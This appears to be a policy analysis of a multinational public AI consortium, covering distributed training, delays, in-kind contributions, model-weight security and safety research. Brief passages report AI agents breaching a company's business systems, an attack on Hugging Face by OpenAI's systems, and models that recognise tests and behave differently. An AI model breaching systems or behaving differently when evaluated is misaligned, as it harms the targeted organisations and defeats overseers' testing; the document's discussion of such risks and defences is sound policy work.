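The Covenant-72B participants exchanged updates for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. Their model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B. On a test of common sense it scored lower, at 80.6 against 84.3. The comparison is imperfect because Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text.

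Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. EFAI's yearly computing allowance would be about 250 times that. Public computing could therefore support much larger distributed training runs than volunteers have managed, but the evidence on quality comes from models far below the frontier.

Evidence on how much training suffers when sites communicate less often is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tests a small model trained across two sites. The model's error score (lower is better) was 34.1 when the sites communicated after every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps, and 36.4 every 512. With four sites, however, communicating every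 128 steps gave a slightly better score than communicating after every step.

Google's newer results are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) found that eight loosely connected groups of chips matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 per cent in one comparison, against 64.4 for conventional training. A consortium should probably still allow for some loss of quality, unless it pays for links fast enough to exchange updates after every step.

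### One missing part and one missing site

Suppose seven members each supply a different part of a machine, and each has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all seven parts arrive on time is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each member would need a 98.5 per cent chance of delivering on time. The International Space Station's partners waited more than two years for the Zvezda module because nobody else was building living quarters.

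Now suppose the seven members supply equal data centres, each with a full copy of the model. If one never opens, the other six have to do its work and the run takes 7/6 as long, so a 100-day run takes about 117 days. If each site has a 90 per cent chance of being ready, there is an 85 per cent chance that no more than one is missing. CERN's computing grid copes with absent sites in much the same way, by having other sites do their work.

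If members supplied computing in ITER's proportions rather than equal shares, losing one of the smaller members would lengthen the run by 10 per cent, and losing the host would lengthen it by 83 per cent.

If the model's layers are split between countries, training needs every data centre. If the fourth country's data centre goes offline, the third has nowhere to send its results and the fifth has nothing to process. The others can take over the missing layers only if they have a recent copy and enough spare memory. One slow data centre also slows the whole run.

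Conventional training with full copies can stall too, because every site waits for the slowest before averaging. Douillard and colleagues addressed this with a central program that collects updates from whichever groups are ready. It waits briefly for slower groups, leaves out any that are still missing, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for eight groups.

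When the program accepted the first update to arrive instead of waiting briefly for others, one model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 per cent. With the wait, the score was 37.0 per cent.

Members who join after a run has started can still help. Google tested this on a small model by making extra chips available for part of the run. Doubling the number of groups during those periods cut the total training time by 25 per cent. Conventional training gained nothing from the same extra chips.

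At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B's training run at some point, but on average only about 17 did so at once. With fewer participants than planned, the organisers continued the run but lengthened the schedule to get through all the text.

These calculations assume that members are late for unrelated reasons. But if seven data centres all need American chips, a single US government decision could make them all miss the same deadline, and adding more sites wouldn't reduce that risk.

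### Why data, methods and people are harder to promise

A contract for computing time can specify the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the date. A contract for a dataset can specify its size, format and legal rights, but the members won't know how useful the text is until they train on it.

A late dataset rarely has to stop the run, because developers can change the mix of training text along the way. The Covenant-72B team, for example, saved about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data for the end of training. A member that delivered a collection of legal texts six weeks late might miss the start of a 100-day run but still be in time for a similar final phase.

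Training methods are harder to divide because their settings depend on other choices. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives a formula relating the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, to the amount of training text, the width of the model and the batch size. Under this formula, doubling the text lowers the rate by about 21 per cent, and doubling the batch size raises it by 41 per cent. If Germany chose the batch size and Japan the data, Canada couldn't set the learning rate until both had decided.

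Engineers also have to make decisions during the run. When progress levelled off late in Covenant-72B's training, the team cut each shared update to 65 per cent of its previous size. A committee of governments would be badly placed to make such a choice, because while its members deliberated, their data centres would all be working on a model that had stopped improving.

Staff are the hardest contribution to specify. A government can promise fifty engineers for two years, but a contract can't easily guarantee that they are good or that they will work well together. The government also has a reason to keep its best people at home. A missing expert may be a unique part in the earlier sense, if nobody else knows how to fix a particular problem.

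Donated computing can work well when one team makes the decisions. In September 2026 the research organisation Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it had begun training the model with computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive. It expected to finish the main phase on 1 December, but Dial reports that the team finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks early. The model needed only about a fiftieth of EFAI's yearly computing, so this is encouraging evidence about how to organise a run with donated computing, but not about whether the approach would work at the frontier.

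### What two years would cost

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, if a consortium designed a model to match the frontier on its planned completion date but delivered it two years late, the model would be about 28 points behind.

| Event | Delay | Points lost |
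|---|---|---|
| One of seven equal sites is missing from a 100-day run | 17 days | 0.6 |
| A part that nobody else makes is six months late | 6 months | 7 |
| A delay like Zvezda's | 2 years | 28 |

The same method gives a rough estimate of the loss from spreading a run over several sites. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the 1.5-fold loss it estimates for eight sites equals about three months of growth, or at most 3.5 points. The real loss is probably smaller, because some progress comes from better methods rather than more compute. A consortium should therefore accept a less efficient run on several sites if the alternative is to wait much more than three months for a single large site.

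The wait for a single site could be far longer than that. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. It still expects companies to prefer one campus where they can get the power, because multiple sites require more permits and engineering and have more things that can fail. But each government in a consortium could look for a few hundred megawatts of spare power, and the first to find it could start before the others.

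The figure of 28 points applies if the consortium doesn't change its plans during the delay. Its engineers could spend the two years adopting better methods, but they would have more trouble keeping the computers adequate. If the computing used for frontier training continued to grow fivefold a year, a cluster that was large enough at the start would have a twenty-fifth of the computing needed two years later.

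Falling 28 points behind would matter less to a consortium that only wanted a fallback model.

### Ageing chips and borrowed coding agents

Promised GPU-hours lose value when they arrive late. If a country orders today's chips and connects them two years late, it may deliver every hour it promised on hardware that the leading companies have begun to replace. An agreement could instead credit each site for the calculations it performs, at a rate that falls over time. That would give the country a reason to connect its chips on time, or at least to buy newer ones.

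Members can still contribute older chips. Google trained a small model on two generations of its processors, and the slowest group ran 18 per cent behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. When the system waited for every group at each exchange, it did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. Letting the central program go ahead after a brief wait raised this to 100 per cent with no clear loss of quality. Members could therefore replace their chips at different times without agreeing on the same type of chip.

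A newcomer would also depend on its competitors' software. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, notes that AI agents already write and run much of the code at leading companies, while a new project would have no good agents of its own. He reports that Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and he thinks other companies may do the same. He budgets $3 billion for foreign AI agents over the first 18 months.

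Leicht expects the dependence to shrink once the project can build its own agents. He thinks that, if things go well, the project could release a frontier model about two years after it launches. But poor early access would make that date harder to meet. If weaker agents made the team 20 per cent less productive, two years of work would take two and a half, and the project would lose another 7 points because of the extra six months.

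The consortium could run open-weight agents on its own computers, which would protect it from being cut off. But it might still not catch up if the leading companies were using better agents to improve their own models.

### Which contributions to accept in kind

The best in-kind contributions are those that the consortium can measure on delivery and manage without if they are late.

| Contribution | What happens if it is late | Best form of payment |
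|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and chips | The run takes longer | Mostly in kind |
| Datasets | The model may be weaker in some subjects | In kind, with cash to fill essential gaps |
| Computers for using the finished model | Only that member waits | In kind |
| Links between sites | Several sites may have to wait | Cash |
| Researchers and engineers | Work may stop | Cash |
| Training code and methods | Work may stop | Cash, with one team in charge |
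| Coding agents and rented computing | Work slows down | Cash |

European governments already have some computers to offer. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how engineers adapted shared public machines to train a model of about a trillion parameters, which many people had thought infeasible.

Computers for running the finished model are the easiest contribution. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Each country can pay for its own use of the model, at its own pace, without delaying the others.

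The consortium could buy chips centrally or let each government buy its own. A central buyer might get better prices, and an American company might find it easier to obtain export licences. But national purchases let governments keep control of the hardware, and the loss of one shipment wouldn't necessarily stop the run.

The consortium should pay for staff in cash, even if governments would rather lend their own. Leicht's plan includes about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each and another 3,000 technical staff. Few public institutions could pay such salaries to people on loan. He budgets $65 billion for personnel, or 13 per cent of the project's $500 billion cost.

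Leicht expects chips and data centres to cost $275–300 billion. If members supplied all of them in kind, they would still need at least $200 billion in cash, 40 per cent of the total. ITER's members make only 10 to 20 per cent of their contributions in cash, and some have struggled to pay even that.

Part of the cash should go into a reserve for renting computers when a member fails to deliver. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so replacing a site of that size for three months would cost $3.75 billion. Despite the expense, the consortium could rent a replacement, whereas ITER can't rent a missing sector of its vacuum vessel.

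The managers would also need authority to begin without a late member's site and to change the data or the training method without a vote. If the founding agreement required every member's data centre to take part, the sites would no longer be interchangeable, and the chance of starting on time would fall back to 48 per cent.

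## Keeping the model weights secure among several governments

If every country's data centre has a full copy of the model, a training run can continue when one member is late. But the consortium then has more copies to guard, and a thief needs to steal only one. Its other secrets, besides the weights, leak in different ways.

### What can leak

The weights are the most valuable target because they save a thief the whole cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. But weights are easier to guard than most of the consortium's other secrets, because they fill terabytes of storage, which makes them slow to copy, and most staff can work without reading them directly.

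Training methods are much more compact than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who gained 16 months' worth of methods could therefore get the same result with a quarter of the computing. The main defence is to divide the methods among employees so that no one knows all of them. This slows research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

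Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so competitors may gain little from stealing it. A leak would be more serious if a member had contributed hospital records or tax files.

Even if the weights are perfectly secure, a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. The consortium can limit how many answers each member receives and monitor for unusual use, but a government that contributed in exchange for heavy use will object to a tight limit.

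Some of these secrets need more protection than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that an organisation might reasonably choose the fourth of five security levels for its weights and only the second for its methods.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined its levels in 2024 by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
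|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The measures become much more demanding at the higher security levels. RAND recommended two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

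The talk *Security* notes that laboratories don't publicly state which level they have reached. Leading laboratories are probably near the middle of RAND's scale, able to stop most criminals but not a major state that has made them a priority. SL5 is still only a goal. In March 2026, a task force that works with security staff from leading laboratories published a first draft of a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

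In October 2026, an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). It isn't clear from the criminal complaint what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings.

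Later in October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the intrusion never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was.

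Both incidents put methods at more risk than weights, because engineers discuss methods in meetings and messages. Cathedral said in a draft report that its agents had reached internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Both efforts were also tiny compared with the attacks SL5 is meant to stop. Cathedral was only months old, whereas Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

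### One site or seven

Suppose a data centre has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing the weights. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has good data on the real risk. The chance of at least one loss over three years is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent.

If seven countries each have a site with a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing the weights, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses them within three years is 35 per cent (1 − 0.98²¹). To lower this to 6 per cent, the three-year risk for a single site, each site would have to cut its yearly risk to 0.3 per cent.

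The risks probably aren't independent, though. If all seven sites used the same chips and software, and a flaw in these was the only danger, they would lose the weights together or not at all. The overall risk would then be 6 per cent, the same as for one site. But a thief who needs only one copy may try the sites in turn and stop after the first success. If no more than one site ever lost the weights, the sites' risks would add up to 41 per cent.

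Adding members could also change the 2 per cent risk. Every new country brings more staff, suppliers and connections to protect, although governments can warn one another about threats and share the cost of better security. The weakest site matters most. If six sites were perfectly secure and the seventh had a 10 per cent yearly risk, the consortium would still have a 27 per cent chance of losing the weights within three years.

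These figures cover only theft. A member that already has a copy can break the rules without stealing anything.

### Four ways to hold the weights

The consortium could keep the weights at one site, give every country a copy, divide control among the members or rely on secure hardware. It could also combine some of these.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Cost in speed | Could a host government seize the weights? |
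|---|---|---|---|
| One guarded site, with black-box access for members | The weights and most methods | Small, if the site has enough computing | Yes |
| A copy in every country | Each member's access to the model | None for local use | Each host already has them |
| Divided keys or weights | The model against any one member | Small for keys, large for weights | With keys, only while the model is running; with weights, only its own share |
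| Secure hardware | The weights while the model is running | Some, plus years of chip development | Yes, if it can defeat the hardware |

The draft SL5 standard comes closest to the first arrangement. It keeps weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of computers that must each fit within one facility. Each enclave has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. If the limit were one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take 23 days to leave, giving the security team time to notice.

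Members could still take part from their own countries. The standard allows an isolated network to connect guarded sites in different places, and experiments that don't need direct access to the weights can run outside the enclaves. So a government whose data centre couldn't hold the main model could still contribute computing for research.

The limit on outgoing data conflicts with training the main model at several sites. Sites with full copies have to exchange terabytes of adjustments, and the draft requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across distant sites infeasible, but speculate that for some kinds of training, sites could exchange adjustments by physical delivery once a day. If each training step takes 10 seconds, daily exchanges would be 8,640 steps apart, about 17 times the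 standard gap of 500 steps in Google's original tests. The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could be secure enough to replace the deliveries.

Isolation also makes black-box access less convenient. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so an official in Rome couldn't query the model over the internet. Members could use the strongest model from guarded offices and run weaker ones at home. Brundage similarly proposes distributing distilled models, usually smaller ones trained on a larger model's answers.

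The main political weakness of keeping the weights at a single site is the host country. The members could sign a treaty that made the building inviolable, like an embassy, but the host would still control the police and the power supply, so it could take the weights or cut off the other members. If every member had a copy, no host could stop the others from using the model. But members could change their copies in secret or keep them after leaving, and shipping the weights might require export licences.

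#### Dividing the key

As a compromise, the consortium could store encrypted backups of the weights in several countries and divide the key so that several members had to agree to use it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a method for dividing a key this way.

Suppose Northland, Westland and Southland want any two of them to be able to recover a key, which is the number 12. A trusted machine chooses a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 12 + 5x. It gives Northland the value at x = 1, which is 17, Westland the value at x = 2, which is 22, and Southland the value at x = 3, which is 27. Many lines pass through any one of these points, so no country can work out the key alone. But any two countries can draw the line through their points and find the key at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve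 if more than two members have to agree.

A consortium of seven might give each member one share and require any five to recover the model, so it could still do so if two members refused to help. If a thief had an independent 6 per cent chance of obtaining each member's share over three years, the chance of obtaining at least five would be about 1 in 68,000.

That protection ends when the members use the key, because a computer needs readable weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. The SL5 draft also requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. A consortium could require these two people to come from different countries, although the host could still try to overrule them by force.

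The members could instead divide the weights, with each country running a seventh of the model's layers. No host would then have a complete model. But each token of an answer would have to pass through all seven countries. If each leg took 10 milliseconds, transit would add almost six minutes to a 5,000-token answer. Losing any one country's site would also stop the model from running.

#### Hardware that hides the weights

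Secure hardware could protect the weights after the members had combined their shares of the key. The technique, *confidential computing*, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine. With a divided key, it might work like this:

1. A chip sends the members a signed record that proves its identity and shows what software it is running.
2. Five members check the record and send their shares of the key in a form that only that chip can read.
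3. The chip rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
4. The approved software releases the model's answers but not the weights.

A host government that seized the building would have the chips but, at least in principle, could not read the weights. RAND considered the technology for protecting them promising but not ready for production in mid-2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs aren't intended to resist physical attacks. This is a serious weakness for a consortium, because a host government could keep the chips for as long as it liked.

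Chip designers have to add stronger protection before manufacturing begins, so it will take years. Brundage argues that governments will probably need to push for it, since individual companies have little bargaining power over Nvidia while chips are scarce. Even with stronger protection, the members would have to trust the chipmaker and its government.

#### Which arrangement to choose

Until secure hardware improves, the best arrangement is probably one guarded site for the strongest model, with encrypted backups abroad and a divided key. The backups would prevent the host from denying the model to everyone else, but the host could still copy it. The members should therefore choose a host they trust not to seize the weights, even if another country offers cheaper power.

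Using a single site could delay training, because the site may have to wait years for a large enough power connection. Most governments would also have to give up hosting the main model. A consortium that wanted only a modest fallback model might reasonably accept a lower security level and train across several sites.

Brundage proposes that the members reach SL5 before they pool their most advanced capabilities. On the task force's timetable, that could mean waiting until 2028 or 2029, and a model could fall well behind in two years. The members could use the time to build the site, which they should design for SL5 from the start because Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add features such as specialised buildings at short notice.

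### Staff, suppliers and intelligence services

Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If seven governments each insisted on access for ten of their own engineers, the consortium would start with 70 people with access. It could reduce the risk by giving most of them tools that run tests on the model without letting them copy the weights.

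The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most secure areas without an escort. At least two of them must be there at a time, and they face new checks every 13 months. According to the draft, companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. A consortium of governments has that advantage, but its members may have different standards, as Urenco's partners discovered after the Dutch cleared A. Q. Khan. For the most sensitive jobs, a second member government should probably approve each candidate. That would slow hiring, which is already difficult for a public project.

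Suppliers need similar attention, and the draft applies its security rules to subcontractors and the firms that supply them. According to Anthropic's account in *AI start-up founded by former DOGE members says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, Cathedral tried for several days to get into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to business software from outside suppliers. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report, said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

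A consortium that promised each member a fair return would have to check suppliers in more countries. As with the small Australian firm in the F-35 programme, the practical defence is to give each supplier as little access as possible. Office software, for example, should have no connection to the network that holds the weights.

Intelligence services are a harder problem because those best able to protect the weights could also be the best able to steal them. Brundage suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test a joint project's defences. But an agency that found a weakness could keep it secret for its own use, and allies sometimes spy on one another. Brundage also warns that close government involvement could let national security agencies capture the project, or make it look as if they had.

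The members could reduce this risk by having agencies from at least two countries run each test together and report every weakness to the central organisation. The testers would not need a copy of the weights. Help from the United States might also reflect American priorities, since a proposal published by the American think tank IFP presents reaching SL5 as a national effort.

Not every member needs the same access. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European laboratory with tiers of membership, so that more countries can join without receiving the laboratory's most sensitive technology. But a country in a lower tier would have to rely on higher-tier members for the model, and might expect to contribute less.

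### Publishing the weights

The consortium could avoid most of these arrangements by publishing the weights. RAND notes that guarding individual copies has no value once a model is public. No host could deny the model to the others, and a member that left with a copy would have only what was already public. Staff would still need to protect private data and any methods the consortium wanted to keep secret, though the weights can reveal some of those methods.

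Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine and adapt it. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes an earlier debate over publication, in which a Stanford policy brief said there was only limited evidence that models such as Meta's Llama 2 added to the risks from existing technology. That was a reasonable argument about Llama 2, but it doesn't settle the question for models like those in the June 2026 export dispute, which could find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

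Releasing the weights openly would simplify security, but the members would lose any practical way to withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. Users could remove its safeguards, and the consortium would have no usage records to help it detect misuse. The consortium would also find it harder to charge for access. Countries that had contributed nothing could use the model on the same terms as contributors, which weakens the incentive to join.

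How much the security of the weights matters depends on the consortium's aims. A project that wants a fallback, or a model that works well in smaller languages, loses relatively little by publishing the weights if the model is not dangerous, but one that wants to compete at the frontier would be giving its main product to its competitors.

The members could also publish each model a year after training it, by which time better ones would probably exist. In the earlier example, seven independent sites would have a 13 per cent chance of losing the weights during that year, compared with 35 per cent over three years. But a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, so the members should check each one before its release date and be willing to keep it secret for longer.

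## What a consortium would do to safety research

Someone has to check first that a model is safe, whether the members then publish its weights or keep them secret. *Safety research* includes this testing and work on making models reliable and hard to misuse. Supporters of a joint project expect it to share the cost of that research, reduce the pressure to hurry, let outside researchers study the model and give several governments the power to stop a release. Critics fear that it would add another competitor or distract governments from inspecting existing companies.

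### A laboratory, a monopoly and a merger

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. The project would have its own computers and engineers but would study existing developers' models under agreements with them. The paper argues that safety research is a public good. Every developer can benefit from a discovery, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it, and a joint budget would help address this problem. The project would publish findings that make AI safer, while its members could own or cheaply license inventions with commercial value.

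*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much more drastic arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Its staff could abort a training run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs of more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit.

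That limit would be hard to maintain. Covenant-72B, the model that scattered participants trained over the internet, used about half the computing it allows. If better methods have continued to halve the computing needed every eight months, a limit that was right in October 2023 should now be about 27 times lower. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time, but each reduction would affect more universities and ordinary companies. They leave aside how to persuade governments to agree to the ban.

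Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, proposes that the existing companies merge their work in stages, starting with security and safety. They would try to break one another's models and agree on the conditions for building more powerful ones. To make going first less risky, one company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, wait for another to do the same and then raise its share to 3 per cent. Companies could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined.

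### More time or one more competitor

Brundage argues that a project well ahead of its rivals could slow down when it ran into a safety problem. If it were 18 months ahead, for example, it could spend six months on the problem and still lead by a year. He accepts that developers outside the project would limit how long it could wait.

This advantage depends on the leading companies joining. If seven governments set up a new laboratory while American and Chinese companies carry on as before, they add another developer without slowing the others. A laboratory that starts behind has no lead that would give it time for safety work, and ministers may press it to catch up so that they can justify the cost.

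The AI Safety Project avoids this problem because it wouldn't train a frontier model. A consortium that only wanted a fallback model would also have less reason to rush. But neither would do much to slow the leading companies. Governments would probably need those companies' cooperation to reduce racing by much.

A consortium's model could still help safety research, because outside researchers could study it without a company's permission and no company could later withdraw their access. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international developer's technology could give experts a head start in studying threats that other AI systems are likely to pose. A consortium behind the frontier, though, would get a head start only on threats from developers even further behind.

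### What safety researchers might give away

Ho and colleagues warn that researchers who study a model closely could copy it by taking the weights, training an imitation on its answers or working out how the developer built it. Companies therefore have good reason to refuse the access that the AI Safety Project would need.

Some findings are risky in themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if researchers made a model easier to understand by getting the same performance from a smaller neural network, other people could use the technique to make the largest networks much more capable. They propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A consortium that did this couldn't adopt CERN's rule of publishing its results.

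Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up information and reviewing research internally. These measures would reduce leaks but leave fewer people able to spot a mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress than one closed facility. As a compromise, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be harder to secure than a single facility.

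A consortium that included rivals such as the United States and China would have to choose its research topics with particular care. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues considered how far cooperation on safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. They concluded that shared safety protocols and methods for verifying agreements might be suitable for rival states to work on together.

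### Where the researchers would come from

A consortium would probably hire many of its safety researchers from the companies whose models most need checking. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that safety research may work best close to where those models are developed. Chatham House, a British research institute, adds that an outside laboratory would depend on what companies told it and might learn of problems late. Some researchers might also be reluctant to work somewhere without the most capable models.

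Ho and colleagues propose joint appointments and advisory roles so that researchers wouldn't have to leave their companies. They also hope that a prestigious project would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. An international laboratory might have an advantage over company teams because, as Chatham House suggests, it could negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them.

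A consortium that reviewed other developers' models would take far fewer people from those developers than one that tried to build a rival. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks to study Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year's work for one person. Leicht's plan for a new frontier developer calls for more than 3,000 technical staff.

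### Inspecting before building

Many people who worry about advanced AI would rather have governments regulate existing developers than start a new one. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of leading AI companies and ten Nobel prize winners, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Chatham House warns that a focus on technical fixes could distract from regulation, accountability and public engagement.

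On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. They made three main demands, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*:

- Companies should have to test models before releasing them and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
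- UN members should consider a new body to set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories have little power to inspect the leading developers in those two countries, though they could require tests of any model sold in their own. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

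Finland, Germany and the Netherlands signed the call and helped launch EFAI ten weeks later, so they evidently consider inspection and a joint laboratory compatible. A consortium could also accept mandatory testing of its own model before other developers did, which would give its members' evaluators practice. But inspection can cover models that people already use, whereas a new laboratory's safety rules would apply only to its own models. A government with enough money or political attention for only one would probably reduce the risk more by choosing inspection.

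Hausenloy and colleagues object that checks on a finished model come too late, because the model could become dangerous during training. This is a good reason to inspect training as well, but it doesn't show that governments have to take over development.

### Safety work that members could contribute

Members can do some safety work at home, depending on how much access to the model it requires. Ho and colleagues say researchers can develop tests and *red-teaming* methods (ways of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) by sending the model questions over a network. *Interpretability* research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, requires the weights but may not require the latest model.

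| Safety work | Access needed | How a member could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and red-teaming methods | The model's answers | Develop them at home |
| Test facilities | The model, or a connection to it | Supply a secure building and computers |
| Interpretability tools | Weights, perhaps of an older model | Develop them at home and use them at the guarded site |
| Independent review | Safety reports and supporting evidence | Lend reviewers |
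| Checks during training | Unfinished versions, training records and engineers | Lend staff to work on site |

A member could contribute reviews like METR's (2026) of part of an Anthropic risk report. METR examined Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix explaining the differences. A reviewer can do much of this work from documents, but has to rely on the developer to include the right evidence.

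If several members supply tests, they also need common methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If Japan tested the model with a web browser and Canada without one, they might reach different conclusions about the same weights.

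The members should also keep some tests secret from the engineers training the model, who might otherwise train it to pass. Unlike with a magnet or a data centre, the central organisation would then have to give credit for an in-kind contribution that most of its own staff couldn't inspect. A small group of evaluators from other countries could check the test's quality.

Testing the final model from outside can miss serious problems. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers may use a dangerous model internally long before they release it. The risk also depends on the developers' monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see in the model's answers. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo says final tests could not have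 caught what led to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems in 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Two AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices, and a consortium could use similar arrangements for inspectors from its members. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes reported that the six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

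The first major report from this work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check it.

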